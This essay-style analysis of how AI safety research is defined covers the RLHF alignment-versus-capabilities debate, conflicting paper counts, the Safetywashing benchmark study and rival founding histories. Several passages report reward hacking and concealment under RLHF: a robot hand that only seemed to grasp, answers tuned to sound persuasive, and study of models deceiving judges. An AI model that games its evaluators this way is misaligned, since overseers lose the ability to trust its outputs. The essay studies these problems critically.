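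OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment is cleaner than any of these. Raters clearly preferred the full method to imitation alone, but that is weak evidence about revenue. RLHF probably helped make chatbots sellable, particularly by making them less likely to embarrass their owners. The evidence doesn't support crediting it with everything that followed from ChatGPT.

Investment is also a poor criterion for classifying research, because it depends on how a company releases its work. A participant in another discussion pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before ChatGPT and kept using it for research without creating any excitement. The same method had almost no effect on investors until a company released the result to everyone. If attracting money is enough to make something capabilities research, the decision to offer ChatGPT on a free website also counts.

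### Useful or under control

In the 2022 thread, a critic wrote that InstructGPT was "not more aligned" than GPT-3, only better at many tasks. The critic said that companies now had an easy way to train away visible problems, and that nobody had learned how to give a model a particular goal. Christiano answered that he would call InstructGPT more aligned because, to the extent that it was trying to do anything, it was mostly trying to do what its user wanted. The critic still suspected that most of what went on inside InstructGPT was directed at producing text like its training data, with a few helpful habits added.

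Christiano and the critic mostly agreed about how the model behaved. Christiano used "aligned" to describe its behavior on ordinary requests, while the critic used it to describe whatever inside the model produced that behavior, about which there was very little evidence either way. Christiano accepted that some bad behavior might be left over from the original training, but he thought it would probably disappear in larger models.

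If alignment means getting a system to pursue what its users intend, InstructGPT was an advance. But users can intend harm, and InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. Following such requests made it better aligned with the user but less safe for everyone else. This result is hard to describe for anyone who treats alignment and safety as the same thing.

The checklist in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* has a related difficulty. It classifies following clear instructions as a general capability, yet doing what people ask is close to what most researchers mean by alignment. The checklist will therefore nearly always count a technique's success at this against it. It allows for some of this by treating such a result as evidence about a project rather than proof. Other writers accept the overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to choosing projects,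 argues that multiple past and present research efforts have advanced both at once.

Buck tried to separate the two at the level of projects. Making RLHF itself more efficient probably helps alignment a little but may also boost capabilities, so Buck normally advised against working on it. Buck thought it was promising to use RLHF as one part of a larger scheme, such as one where AI systems help people judge other AI systems, and expected much of the best alignment research to look like that. A reader questioned the distinction, because needing fewer judgments would help alignment by letting developers use experts with plenty of time to think, while the larger schemes would also help companies release products. The reader had a point, which suggests that the usefulness argument can't be used to sort even individual projects very reliably.

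### Would companies have built it anyway?

In the comments on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, its author argues that companies fix visible faults without help from alignment researchers, and on this view RLHF is ordinary product maintenance. Customers complain, engineers log the problem, and someone collects examples and trains the fault away.

The earlier history gives some support to counting RLHF as capabilities research, since TAMER and *Deep TAMER* came from researchers outside the safety teams. One forum commenter complained of feeling "gaslit" by people who treated RLHF as a new invention, because to the commenter it seemed the most straightforward use of reinforcement learning imaginable.

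But having the idea for RLHF is different from building a working system, and it is hard to find a company that built one independently. The critic who made the ten-billion-dollar argument observed that when ChatGPT came out, no laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF operation. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too. It is hard to tell what would have happened without safety researchers, because almost everyone whose work might show it was a safety researcher or worked with one.

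The inevitability argument also weakens the argument about money. If companies would have had RLHF just as soon without safety researchers, then developing it did not speed up investment. Both arguments can hold only if the researchers brought RLHF forward by some period, perhaps a year or two. In that case, the researchers are responsible for the effects of its earlier arrival, but not for everything RLHF has done since. Christiano accepted this way of counting and said that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of any work is to get something done sooner.

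The weakest of the four reasons for reclassifying RLHF is that it would have been developed anyway. Airlines have a strong incentive to pay for research on preventing crashes, but that research is still safety research. Critch gave robustness a low score for a similar reason, but he was deciding which research deserved more effort, not which belonged to the field.

### Training models to look good

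*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* explains the concealment argument with a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but also make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers are no better off. RLHF similarly rewards whatever people approve of, including faults they systematically overlook. The essay's real example is OpenAI's robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. A commenter objected that the essay sorted cases into those where trial and error works and those where it fails, when RLHF might fix some problems and hide others, and the balance could still be good enough.

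The commenter davidad made a more exact version of the argument under Buck's post. In ordinary text, sounding well reasoned tends to go with being right, so people who generate many answers and keep the ones they like benefit from that connection. But training the model on their approval, davidad argued, pushes it to find answers that sound right whether or not they are.

Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a toy model of this. Each answer mixes three ingredients. Ingredient a makes it both true and persuasive, b makes it true but no more persuasive, and c makes it persuasive but no truer. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, and

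truth = αa + βb

persuasiveness = αa + γc

Suppose that a and b average 1, that c averages 2, that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the three weights start out equal. The average answer then scores 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Someone who wants a persuasiveness of 2 can get it in two ways:

| Method | Persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Generate many answers and keep one that scores 2 | 2 | 1.17 |
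| Adjust the weights to make the average answer as persuasive as possible | 2 | 0 |

Selecting persuasive answers yields truer ones, because a persuasive answer probably has a lot of ingredient a. Training puts all the weight on ingredient c, and the truth disappears. However, selection requires generating many answers, since only about one in 60 is persuasive enough.

Buck replied that real RLHF includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so training should mostly make the answers people like more common and otherwise leave the pattern of answers unchanged. He argued that this is no worse in general than selecting the best of many answers. Christiano added that the toy model can't become more truthful and more persuasive at the same time, because its weights have to add up to 1, so the example partly assumes its conclusion. Marks doubted that the toy model explained the failures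 researchers had actually seen, since those also happen with selection. The best evidence for concealment is still experimental, and it includes the robot hand and the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, which got worse as their scores went up.

Christiano also addressed the objection that RLHF conceals models' faults. He wrote that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the raw faults, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its judges. Without RLHF, he argued, engineers would hide the same faults with many other hacks.

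Even if the critics are right, they have shown that RLHF is a poor and perhaps dangerous alignment method, not that it is capabilities research. A drug that lowers a fever without treating the infection still came out of medical research. The two complaints have little to do with each other. A list of RLHF's problems that circulated in early 2023 has 21 entries, including deception, unreliable judges and the cost of human labor, and only one is about speeding up capabilities.

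### Intention, effect and what would have happened otherwise

People who disagree about RLHF often accept the same facts and apply different rules. Its defenders usually start from what the researchers were trying to do. The argument about money depends on what the work caused, and the inevitability argument on what would have happened without it. The answers also change with the piece of work in question:

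| Work | What were the researchers trying to do? | What did it lead to? | What if they hadn't done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games | Align AI, and make reinforcement learning more widely useful | Proof that the method could work at scale, but no product | Others were close behind |
| InstructGPT | Align general-purpose models | Much more useful models that made up fewer facts but were no less biased | Disputed, with hardly any independent companies to compare |
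| A company's routine use of RLHF today | Mostly improve a product | Depends on what the judges reward | Another company would do the same |

The last row matters because people tend to argue about "RLHF" as if it were a single thing. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever its judges approve of, so whether it counts as alignment or capabilities work depends on what someone decides to reward and why. A company could use it to build a spam filter, by having people rate the program's decisions, or a program that writes spam, by having people rate how human the messages sound.

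The two labels are compatible for the early work. "In 2017 Christiano was developing the method that would make chatbots sell" is one of Danto's narrative sentences. It is true, but nobody could have known it at the time. It describes his work by a later result without changing what he intended. A historian can therefore call the 2017 paper alignment research by aim and an important step in capabilities by effect. The later result can't justify the claim that the researchers were really doing capabilities work all along, if "really" refers to their intentions. That claim would need evidence from the time, and there is a little, since the 2017 paper gave wider usefulness as a reason for the work alongside misalignment.

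Estimates of alignment spending can depend on an unstated rule about what counts as alignment. In a conversation on 11 December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano said he expected AI developers to put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and thought it would be hard to tell this spending from public relations. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at the same projects, say "that's not real alignment", and arrive at a low total. He thought they should compare their ideas of what counts as progress before comparing percentages.

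Alfour and Christiano disagreed less about RLHF itself. Alfour worried that a well-behaved model would become part of a larger system of models and tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF would not help with that. He also thought that training with human judges might prevent a takeover only until models became more capable than the judges. He still defended RLHF as a first step in alignment research.

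### RLHF since 2023

The reclassification has not become the standard account. Casper, Davies and colleagues, who included Marks and many other safety researchers, surveyed RLHF's problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), after it had become the main way to fine-tune language models. They traced its roots to well before 2017. Their criticisms concern how well RLHF makes systems do what people want, so the survey is closer to the concealment argument than to the argument about money.

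In episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Scott Emmons explained how his team was trying to work out mathematically when RLHF would reward a model for deceiving its judges. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the value of RLHF as undecided. RLHF seems to make today's models more helpful and docile, but it may fail with more capable ones for reasons that more RLHF can't fix.

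Introductions for beginners mostly still call RLHF alignment. The "simplest form" in the title of Kirgis's *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) is RLHF. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, is more specific about what the method is for. It says that most of the training after a model's initial training has some notion of a correct answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's mathematics or runs a software test, and rewards the model if it passes. Preferences are for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. The lecture says that preferences became central because "the alignment community looked to optimize for complicated objectives" like human values.

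In 2022, RLHF was the most visible way to make a language model more useful after its initial training. Developers now have checkable rewards for mathematics and programming, where gains in ability are easiest to see, and can use human preferences for tone, clarity and kindness. This weakens the argument that RLHF counts as capabilities research because it makes models more useful, at least as a description of RLHF today. A historian who looked only at current practice might find RLHF's connection with alignment more natural than it seemed in the month after ChatGPT's release.

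Some participants' later recollections also shift the focus from RLHF to the scaling of language models. In a recorded conversation, a colleague of Amodei's recalled that the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI did the scaling work, partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed. A writer who quoted the exchange had also heard from an OpenAI employee that the company scaled up its models partly so that it could use RLHF on them. The conversation confirms which team did the work, but not that motive. Christiano had said in 2023 that the strongest case against safety researchers' influence was their part in training language models, not RLHF. Anyone who classifies research by its effect on capabilities would have to start with the work on language models.

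The same kind of dispute has begun over newer methods. OpenAI researchers trained a model to follow its answers with a confession of anything it had done wrong, and used another model to judge and reward the confessions. The confessions improved, but Marks, who now works on honesty at Anthropic, suspected that the model had become more thorough rather than more honest, because it had probably been confessing honestly to begin with. One of the researchers checked the model from before this training and found no case where it had deliberately left something out.

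## What happens to the paper counts when the definition changes

Disagreements over whether to include research on robustness, explanation and fairness also affect how large the field of AI safety appears. Four teams have counted AI safety papers, each using a different definition, and two of the counts include many of the same papers.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) made the earliest count and treated ethics, policy, fairness and privacy as parts of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for the words "safe", "robust" and "align", while Roytburg and Miller used long keyword lists. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro) adopted the narrow definition AI companies use in their safety frameworks.

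| Study | Where the papers came from | What counted as safety | How they sorted papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three databases, 1985–2019 | Thirteen topics, from reward hacking to AI policy | Database queries | Strong growth since 2015 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases up to November 2023, plus papers linked to 11 influential ones | Work with a stated need for safe AI | Queries, then reading | 383 papers |
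| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Robust, reliable systems that behave as intended | Keywords, then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6,442 papers: 2,874 safety, 2,959 ethics, 609 mixed |
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Two DeepSeek language models | 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers |

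The choice of search terms can change which field a researcher's work is counted in. Juric and colleagues put "friendly AI", "machine ethics" and "existential risk" in their query for AI ethics, so Yudkowsky's early work and the Andersons' work would count as ethics. Another query collected papers that mentioned "explainable" together with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The journal with the most papers on technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. The team adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but a paper can be relevant to explainability without any concern for harm. Explainability and interpretability were also the largest source of the growth they found, so excluding those topics would remove much of it.

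Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were stricter. They began with 2,783 papers and kept about one in seven. They removed papers without a safety motivation and also those that applied only to one narrow domain. The least common of their eight types of risk was "undesirable behavior", which includes papers about machines that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk.

### The same papers under two definitions

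Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers in their own collection that Roytburg and Miller had already labeled. An appendix to *Whose Safety?* compares the two sets of labels:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

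Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, about 514 still count as safety under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. About 583 count as reliability, 604 as general machine learning, and 181 as ethics. The two teams also used different language models, so the definition may not account for every reclassification. But the pattern fits the difference in definition well, because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, while Silva and Oduro deliberately put them under reliability.

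Adding the reliability papers back still recovers only 58% of the original group. Silva and Oduro say the papers they moved to general machine learning use safety words in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning (RL) as an example. Their 19 safety topics don't include safe exploration, so safe RL has no clear place in their scheme.

The loss is probably larger than the table shows, because the comparison uses labels from a first screening, in which the model kept doubtful papers for a closer look. The second stage dropped nearly a third of all the safety candidates. If the matched papers were dropped at the same rate, about 350 of the 1,882 would remain.

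The two teams agree much more about ethics. One likely reason is that ethics research has its own conferences and a fairly settled list of topics, such as fairness and privacy. Agreement was above 95% at both FAccT and AIES, the main ethics conferences, but only 37.3% at NeurIPS, where authors use words like "robust" and "safe" for many purposes. Of the explainability papers, about 153 went to reliability, 66 to safety, 63 to ethics and 62 to general machine learning, as one would expect of a subject that serves engineers, safety researchers and people who want to know why they were refused a loan.

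### Growth under the narrow definition

On Silva and Oduro's definition, AI safety barely existed at these conferences in 2020 and took off after ChatGPT:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Juric and colleagues saw research growing strongly from 2015, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh from 2016. These accounts describe different sets of papers, so they don't contradict one another. AI safety looks like a subject that grew along with deep learning if the count includes robustness and explainability, and like a response to chatbots if it leaves out most of that work.

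Some of the growth in safety papers since 2020 results from the narrow definition itself. Silva and Oduro count attacks as safety research only when the target is a language model or an agent, so a robustness researcher who switches from attacking image models to attacking chatbots adds to the safety count without changing subject. Many researchers have made that switch. Work on attacking, testing and restricting models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025.

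Silva and Oduro rule out the possibility that their lenient screening produced the growth by letting in more doubtful papers each year, since the count after the second stage rises in step with the count before it. This check doesn't test the definition, which both stages share. A yearly count that included the reliability papers would show how much of the growth comes from researchers changing the systems they study.

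Silva and Oduro also report that safety overtook ethics in 2025. Across all ten conferences, they counted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. That lead of 69 is small given how they sorted the papers. When they checked 30 papers on which two language models had disagreed at the screening stage, they found that their own model had wrongly kept 18. The lead is much more reliable at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where they counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

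### Results that are true by construction

Silva and Oduro send research on social bias in language models to ethics, unless a paper mainly treats bias as a safety problem of advanced models. As they acknowledge, it is then partly true by construction that research on race counts as ethics. They therefore tested their argument about racial harm with three measures that they describe as independent of the label:

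- Attention: 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.
- Vocabulary: of 254 papers that focus on race, 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.
- Place of publication: 55% of those 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers.

The first measure is not really independent, because the definition had already determined which papers counted as safety papers. The second is better, but the language model that coded the vocabulary also received each paper's label, which could have influenced its coding. Place of publication is the strongest of the three, since where a paper appears doesn't depend on a classifier. But Silva and Oduro looked for race only in papers they had already classed as safety or ethics, so they would have missed, for example, a paper on speech recognition for Black speakers that had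 been classed as general machine learning.

The evidence supports Silva and Oduro's claim that researchers rarely publish work on racial harm as safety research. It doesn't show that safety researchers would reject such work, and Silva and Oduro say they were not asking whether race "really" belongs to safety.

### Who works with whom

The definition matters for the network results too. Besides the overall figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one camp, Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them and only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the separate figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

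(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The sum works only if every collaboration belongs to one of those three kinds, but those kinds don't account for the 51% of authors in the network who had matched keywords from both lists. The calculation must therefore either leave these authors out or assign each of them to one side. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialized half of the field.

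The 51% is also doubtful. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its share of safety keywords, and their safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in all kinds of machine-learning papers. A fairness paper that mentions validation would count as mixed. Gemini removed papers that belonged to neither field, but the scores still came from the keywords. Many authors who seem to work on both subjects may only have used keywords from both.

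Roytburg and Miller tested whether the separation could be an accident by shuffling the labels at random and by rewiring the network, and neither reproduced the 83.1%. Their other results are less persuasive. They call the connection between the camps fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this comes from a few people having many co-authors. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs could do so, which means that by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

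### What peer review leaves out

All four counts rely mostly on peer-reviewed work. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that much interesting research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints for practical reasons: they haven't been peer-reviewed, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and finding relevant ones would mean following the same personal connections that the study was trying to measure.

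These are sensible reasons, but following them excludes company reports and much of the writing by Yudkowsky, MIRI and the regulars of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Those authors are more likely than most to write about human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed the forums, yet they also argue that the breadth of their 383 papers challenges the association of AI safety with existential risk. Their sample shows that peer-reviewed safety research is broad, but it is poor evidence of how much of the whole field is concerned with extinction, because they searched where that concern is least likely to appear.

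The same problem affects a result in *Whose Safety?*. Silva and Oduro were surprised to find only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, on scheming, biological risk, dangerous capabilities and the control of untrusted models. But they had excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and AI companies publish many of their dangerous-capability tests in such reports.

In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to fill the gap by adding papers from some individual researchers and 35 organizations, including MIRI, Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their safety collection grew from 383 papers to 1,780, so nearly four-fifths of the papers came from the new search. The most common type of risk changed from noise and outliers to badly specified systems, although the later collection also covers more recent years. They still left out blog posts, which usually lack the information needed for their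 analysis.

They applied the same exclusion rules as before, but started the search from a list of safety organizations, which gives more weight to who wrote a paper. For ethics, they included everything published at FAccT and AIES. Silva and Oduro found that about 66% of ethics papers appear at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, so this rule probably misses most of the fairness research published there. The comparison is therefore between a safety field defined largely by its members and an ethics field defined by its conferences.

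### Testing benchmarks instead of papers

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about definitions with a measurement. They asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

They computed a correlation for each safety benchmark as follows:

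1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. Rescale each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's value on it is its capabilities score. With only two tests that tend to rise together, each would have a weight of 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41.
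3. Rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by the safety benchmark, and compare the rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's correlation. If n models have no ties and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the safety ranking of five models swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four models each differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

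In the real data, the single capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation between models. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A higher score on the safety benchmarks always means safer:

| Subject | What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
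| Alignment | Users' votes between two models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Machine ethics | Predicting moral judgments (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Machine ethics | Conduct in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Machine ethics | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Bias | Stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Bias | Stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Bias | Unequal decisions about loans, scholarships and the like (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
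| Robustness | Three older tests with misleading or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Robustness | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |

About half the benchmarks they studied largely tracked general ability. Results were as divided for image classifiers as for language models. Resistance to naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while the correlation for resistance to small deliberate changes was −0.42. Hendrycks was also on this team, and his ETHICS dataset mostly measured general ability.

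Ren and colleagues criticize benchmarks and also propose defining AI safety, within machine learning, as research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". The resulting boundary is nearly the opposite of Silva and Oduro's. Most of the bias benchmarks meet this definition, but the benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for scalable oversight do not. *Whose Safety?* usually places social bias under ethics, and it places alignment training and scalable oversight under safety.

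### Why a correlation cannot settle membership

A paper could use a "capabilities" benchmark to do good safety research, because a benchmark's correlation with capabilities is measured across a set of models and doesn't describe how a particular paper uses it. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on language tasks. But Ren and colleagues point out that the score can still be useful for comparing two ways of improving confidence estimates on the same model, because the model's ability hardly changes.

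Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation doesn't show that a property is unrelated to safety, either. Richer countries tend to have safer roads, but road safety is a different subject from economic growth. The high correlations are better suited to the team's other purpose, directing effort toward problems that larger models won't solve by themselves.

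Whether a paper counts as safety research can also change after it appears. In a forum post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, the same team wrote that scores on a well-known test of truthfulness had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and that they expected the same change for sycophancy. On their definition, a paper could be safety research when it was written and capabilities research five years later. Their definition also cannot classify work that has no established benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency for that reason, although interpretability is the largest safety topic in Silva and Oduro's count, with 761 papers.

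Newer results suggest that the correlation between capability and safety depends heavily on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, gives a correlation of −0.45 for its first 21 models and −0.16 after adding 19 more. Within single organizations, the correlations averaged close to zero, and models of similar ability from different organizations had different safety scores. A correlation across all models may therefore partly reflect how different companies train their models.

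*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. These results are a good reason to remeasure the relationship between capability and safety for each generation of models.

Measuring safety still leaves open what should count as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 could not do. Someone mainly worried about false medical advice might rank them the other way around.

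## How the boundary picks the founders and the starting date

A definition of AI safety determines which work counts, and histories tend to treat whoever did the earliest of that work as a founder. Five existing histories start anywhere from the 1630s to the 2010s, and much of the difference comes from what each was written to find.

### Five histories

*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, starts earliest. Its first entry, for 1630–1650, is the Golem of Chełm, a creature from Jewish folklore that followed orders literally and, in one version, crushed its maker. The compilers define the field broadly, as reducing risks from AI, but for the years before 2000 they set out to cover fiction and scientific speculation. They therefore include *The Terminator* (1984) but omit Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner.

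Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists new ideas from before and up to 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe. The list begins with Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin among the Machines*, which called on people to destroy every machine before machines became their masters. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and co-authors treat most thought before 2000 as speculation and begin the formal work with Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

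Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) introduces AI safety without naming a founder or founding date. Its table of contents lists a history of neural-network designs but none of AI safety. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety and ethics together to technology ethics, the social study of science and technology, and safety engineering.

| History | Starting date | Founders | Who or what it leaves out | What the author wanted |
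|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Timeline of AI safety* | 1630–1650 for stories, 2000 for organizations | None singled out | Engineering research before 2000 | A record of ideas, organizations and grants |
| Muehlhauser | 1863 | Many people, starting with Butler | Work on ordinary accidents | To show that the ideas grew gradually |
| Burden and co-authors | 2000, after a speculative period | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Early research on safe RL | To show existential safety becoming an academic discipline |
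| Hendrycks | None given | Established disciplines instead of people | Many present harms, which other books cover | To replace vague ideas about risk with "time-tested" models |
| Bo and colleagues | Mid-2010s, with roots in work from the 1980s | Several traditions, plus Bostrom and Yudkowsky for the focus on existential risk | Machine ethics and early AI researchers' own worries | More research with human subjects |

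Burden and co-authors describe a field that grew from "pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". An engineer who was designing safe medical software in the early 1990s would not fit that account well. Bo and colleagues want safety researchers to study people directly, and that request seems less foreign if the field has ancestors in the social sciences. But they document part of that ancestry thinly, since for technology ethics they cite a 2016 book, which is no older than the field they say it helped to produce.

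The histories are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser was working at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. *Timeline of AI safety* describes a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm in almost exactly Muehlhauser's words, and it cites a 2013 post by the same institute, by then called MIRI, for four other entries. *History of AI Risk Thought*, an Alignment Forum wiki article by pedrochaves, openly summarizes Muehlhauser's series. All three histories include Butler, the mathematician I. J. Good and the writer Vernor Vinge, but their agreement reflects little more than Muehlhauser's reading.

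### Five rules and their founders

A historian who applies different rules to the same past will name different founders. If a warning is enough to count, Butler comes first under both rules about aims, because anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe also wants to prevent harm. For those two rules, the table below therefore requires a worked-out method. The dates are the earliest supported by the evidence in these histories and in the work discussed so far, and a new discovery could make any of them earlier.

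| Rule | Earliest qualifying work | Apparent founder | Date | Who disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim of preventing AI catastrophe | *Creating Friendly AI*, a framework for making a self-improving AI benevolent | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | People who worked on smaller accidents, such as Weld, Etzioni and Gordon |
| Any aim of reducing harm from AI | MYCIN's explanations, meant partly to let doctors catch its mistakes | Edward Shortliffe and colleagues | 1970s | People whose methods proved useful for safety but who had other aims, such as Altman |
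| Use of the name "AI safety" | A conference paper with "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in its title | Roman Yampolskiy | 2011 | Everyone who used another name, including Yudkowsky in 2001 |
| Safety-engineering method | RED, a project on designing AI for safety-critical uses | John Fox and colleagues | Early 1990s | People who worked by argument, such as Bostrom, and most machine ethicists |
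| Membership of the present community | The founding of the Singularity Institute | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky | July 2000 | Everyone earlier, and outsiders since |

The case for some of these entries is stronger than for others. The institute's founding has an exact date, 27 July 2000. MYCIN qualifies only because of one of its developers' two reasons for adding explanations; the other was to get doctors to accept the program. The date for RED, short for Rigorously Engineered Decisions, comes from Fox's recollection some twenty years later. A historian who wanted a published account of the method could use Gordon's work on checking adaptive agents, which began to appear in 1998, or Fox's 2000 book.

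The founder and starting date also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), an editorial in a research journal, described the potential for "catastrophic errors" by programs that advise on medicine and industrial processes. If an explosion at a chemical plant counts as a catastrophe, Fox replaces Yudkowsky in the first row and the date moves about ten years earlier, but Yudkowsky stays if only a threat to humanity counts.

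### The Serbelloni conference

In June 1972, ten men met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department, organized the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, attended, along with researchers from Stanford, IBM and Xerox. The only participant from outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a bank director. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, using archives historians had not used before.

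Much of the group's list of risks could come from a recent report on AI safety. They worried that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control "through inability to understand complex systems". They expected "international cut-throat competition", and feared that AI would help "political megalomaniacs". To deal with the loss of control, they suggested research on programs that could understand other programs. Michie gave them the same questionnaire at the start and the end. One question was whether there was a significant risk of an eventual machine takeover.

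That suggestion is a proposal to reduce a danger from AI, but nobody at the meeting developed it. If a proposal were enough, Michie's group would come first under both rules about aims, and the field would begin in 1972 instead of with MYCIN or Yudkowsky. The group's claim to be first is stronger under the broad rule. In 1971 Michie had planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intelligence. By the meeting, the group was also listing benefits. It signed a conclusion that made no commitments and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

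McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls such excuses disingenuous, since the group speculated readily, and attributes them partly to fear for research funding. In a government-backed review, the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British money away from work like Michie's, and Michie knew it. Fear for funding is therefore a reasonable explanation of Michie's caution. It explains McCarthy's less well, because he seems to have sincerely believed that better AI would help people choose better policies.

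The evidence that later safety researchers knew about the conference is very weak. Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the proceedings but did not publish it. Powell found one mention in earlier histories, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend. Michie asked for £4,000 to continue the study for two years and tried to arrange a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, without success. He did publish the results of a later round of the questionnaire, with answers from 67 British and American computer scientists, so forecasters could have read that part. Powell writes that the participants influenced later generations, but doesn't name an AI safety researcher who learned anything from the meeting.

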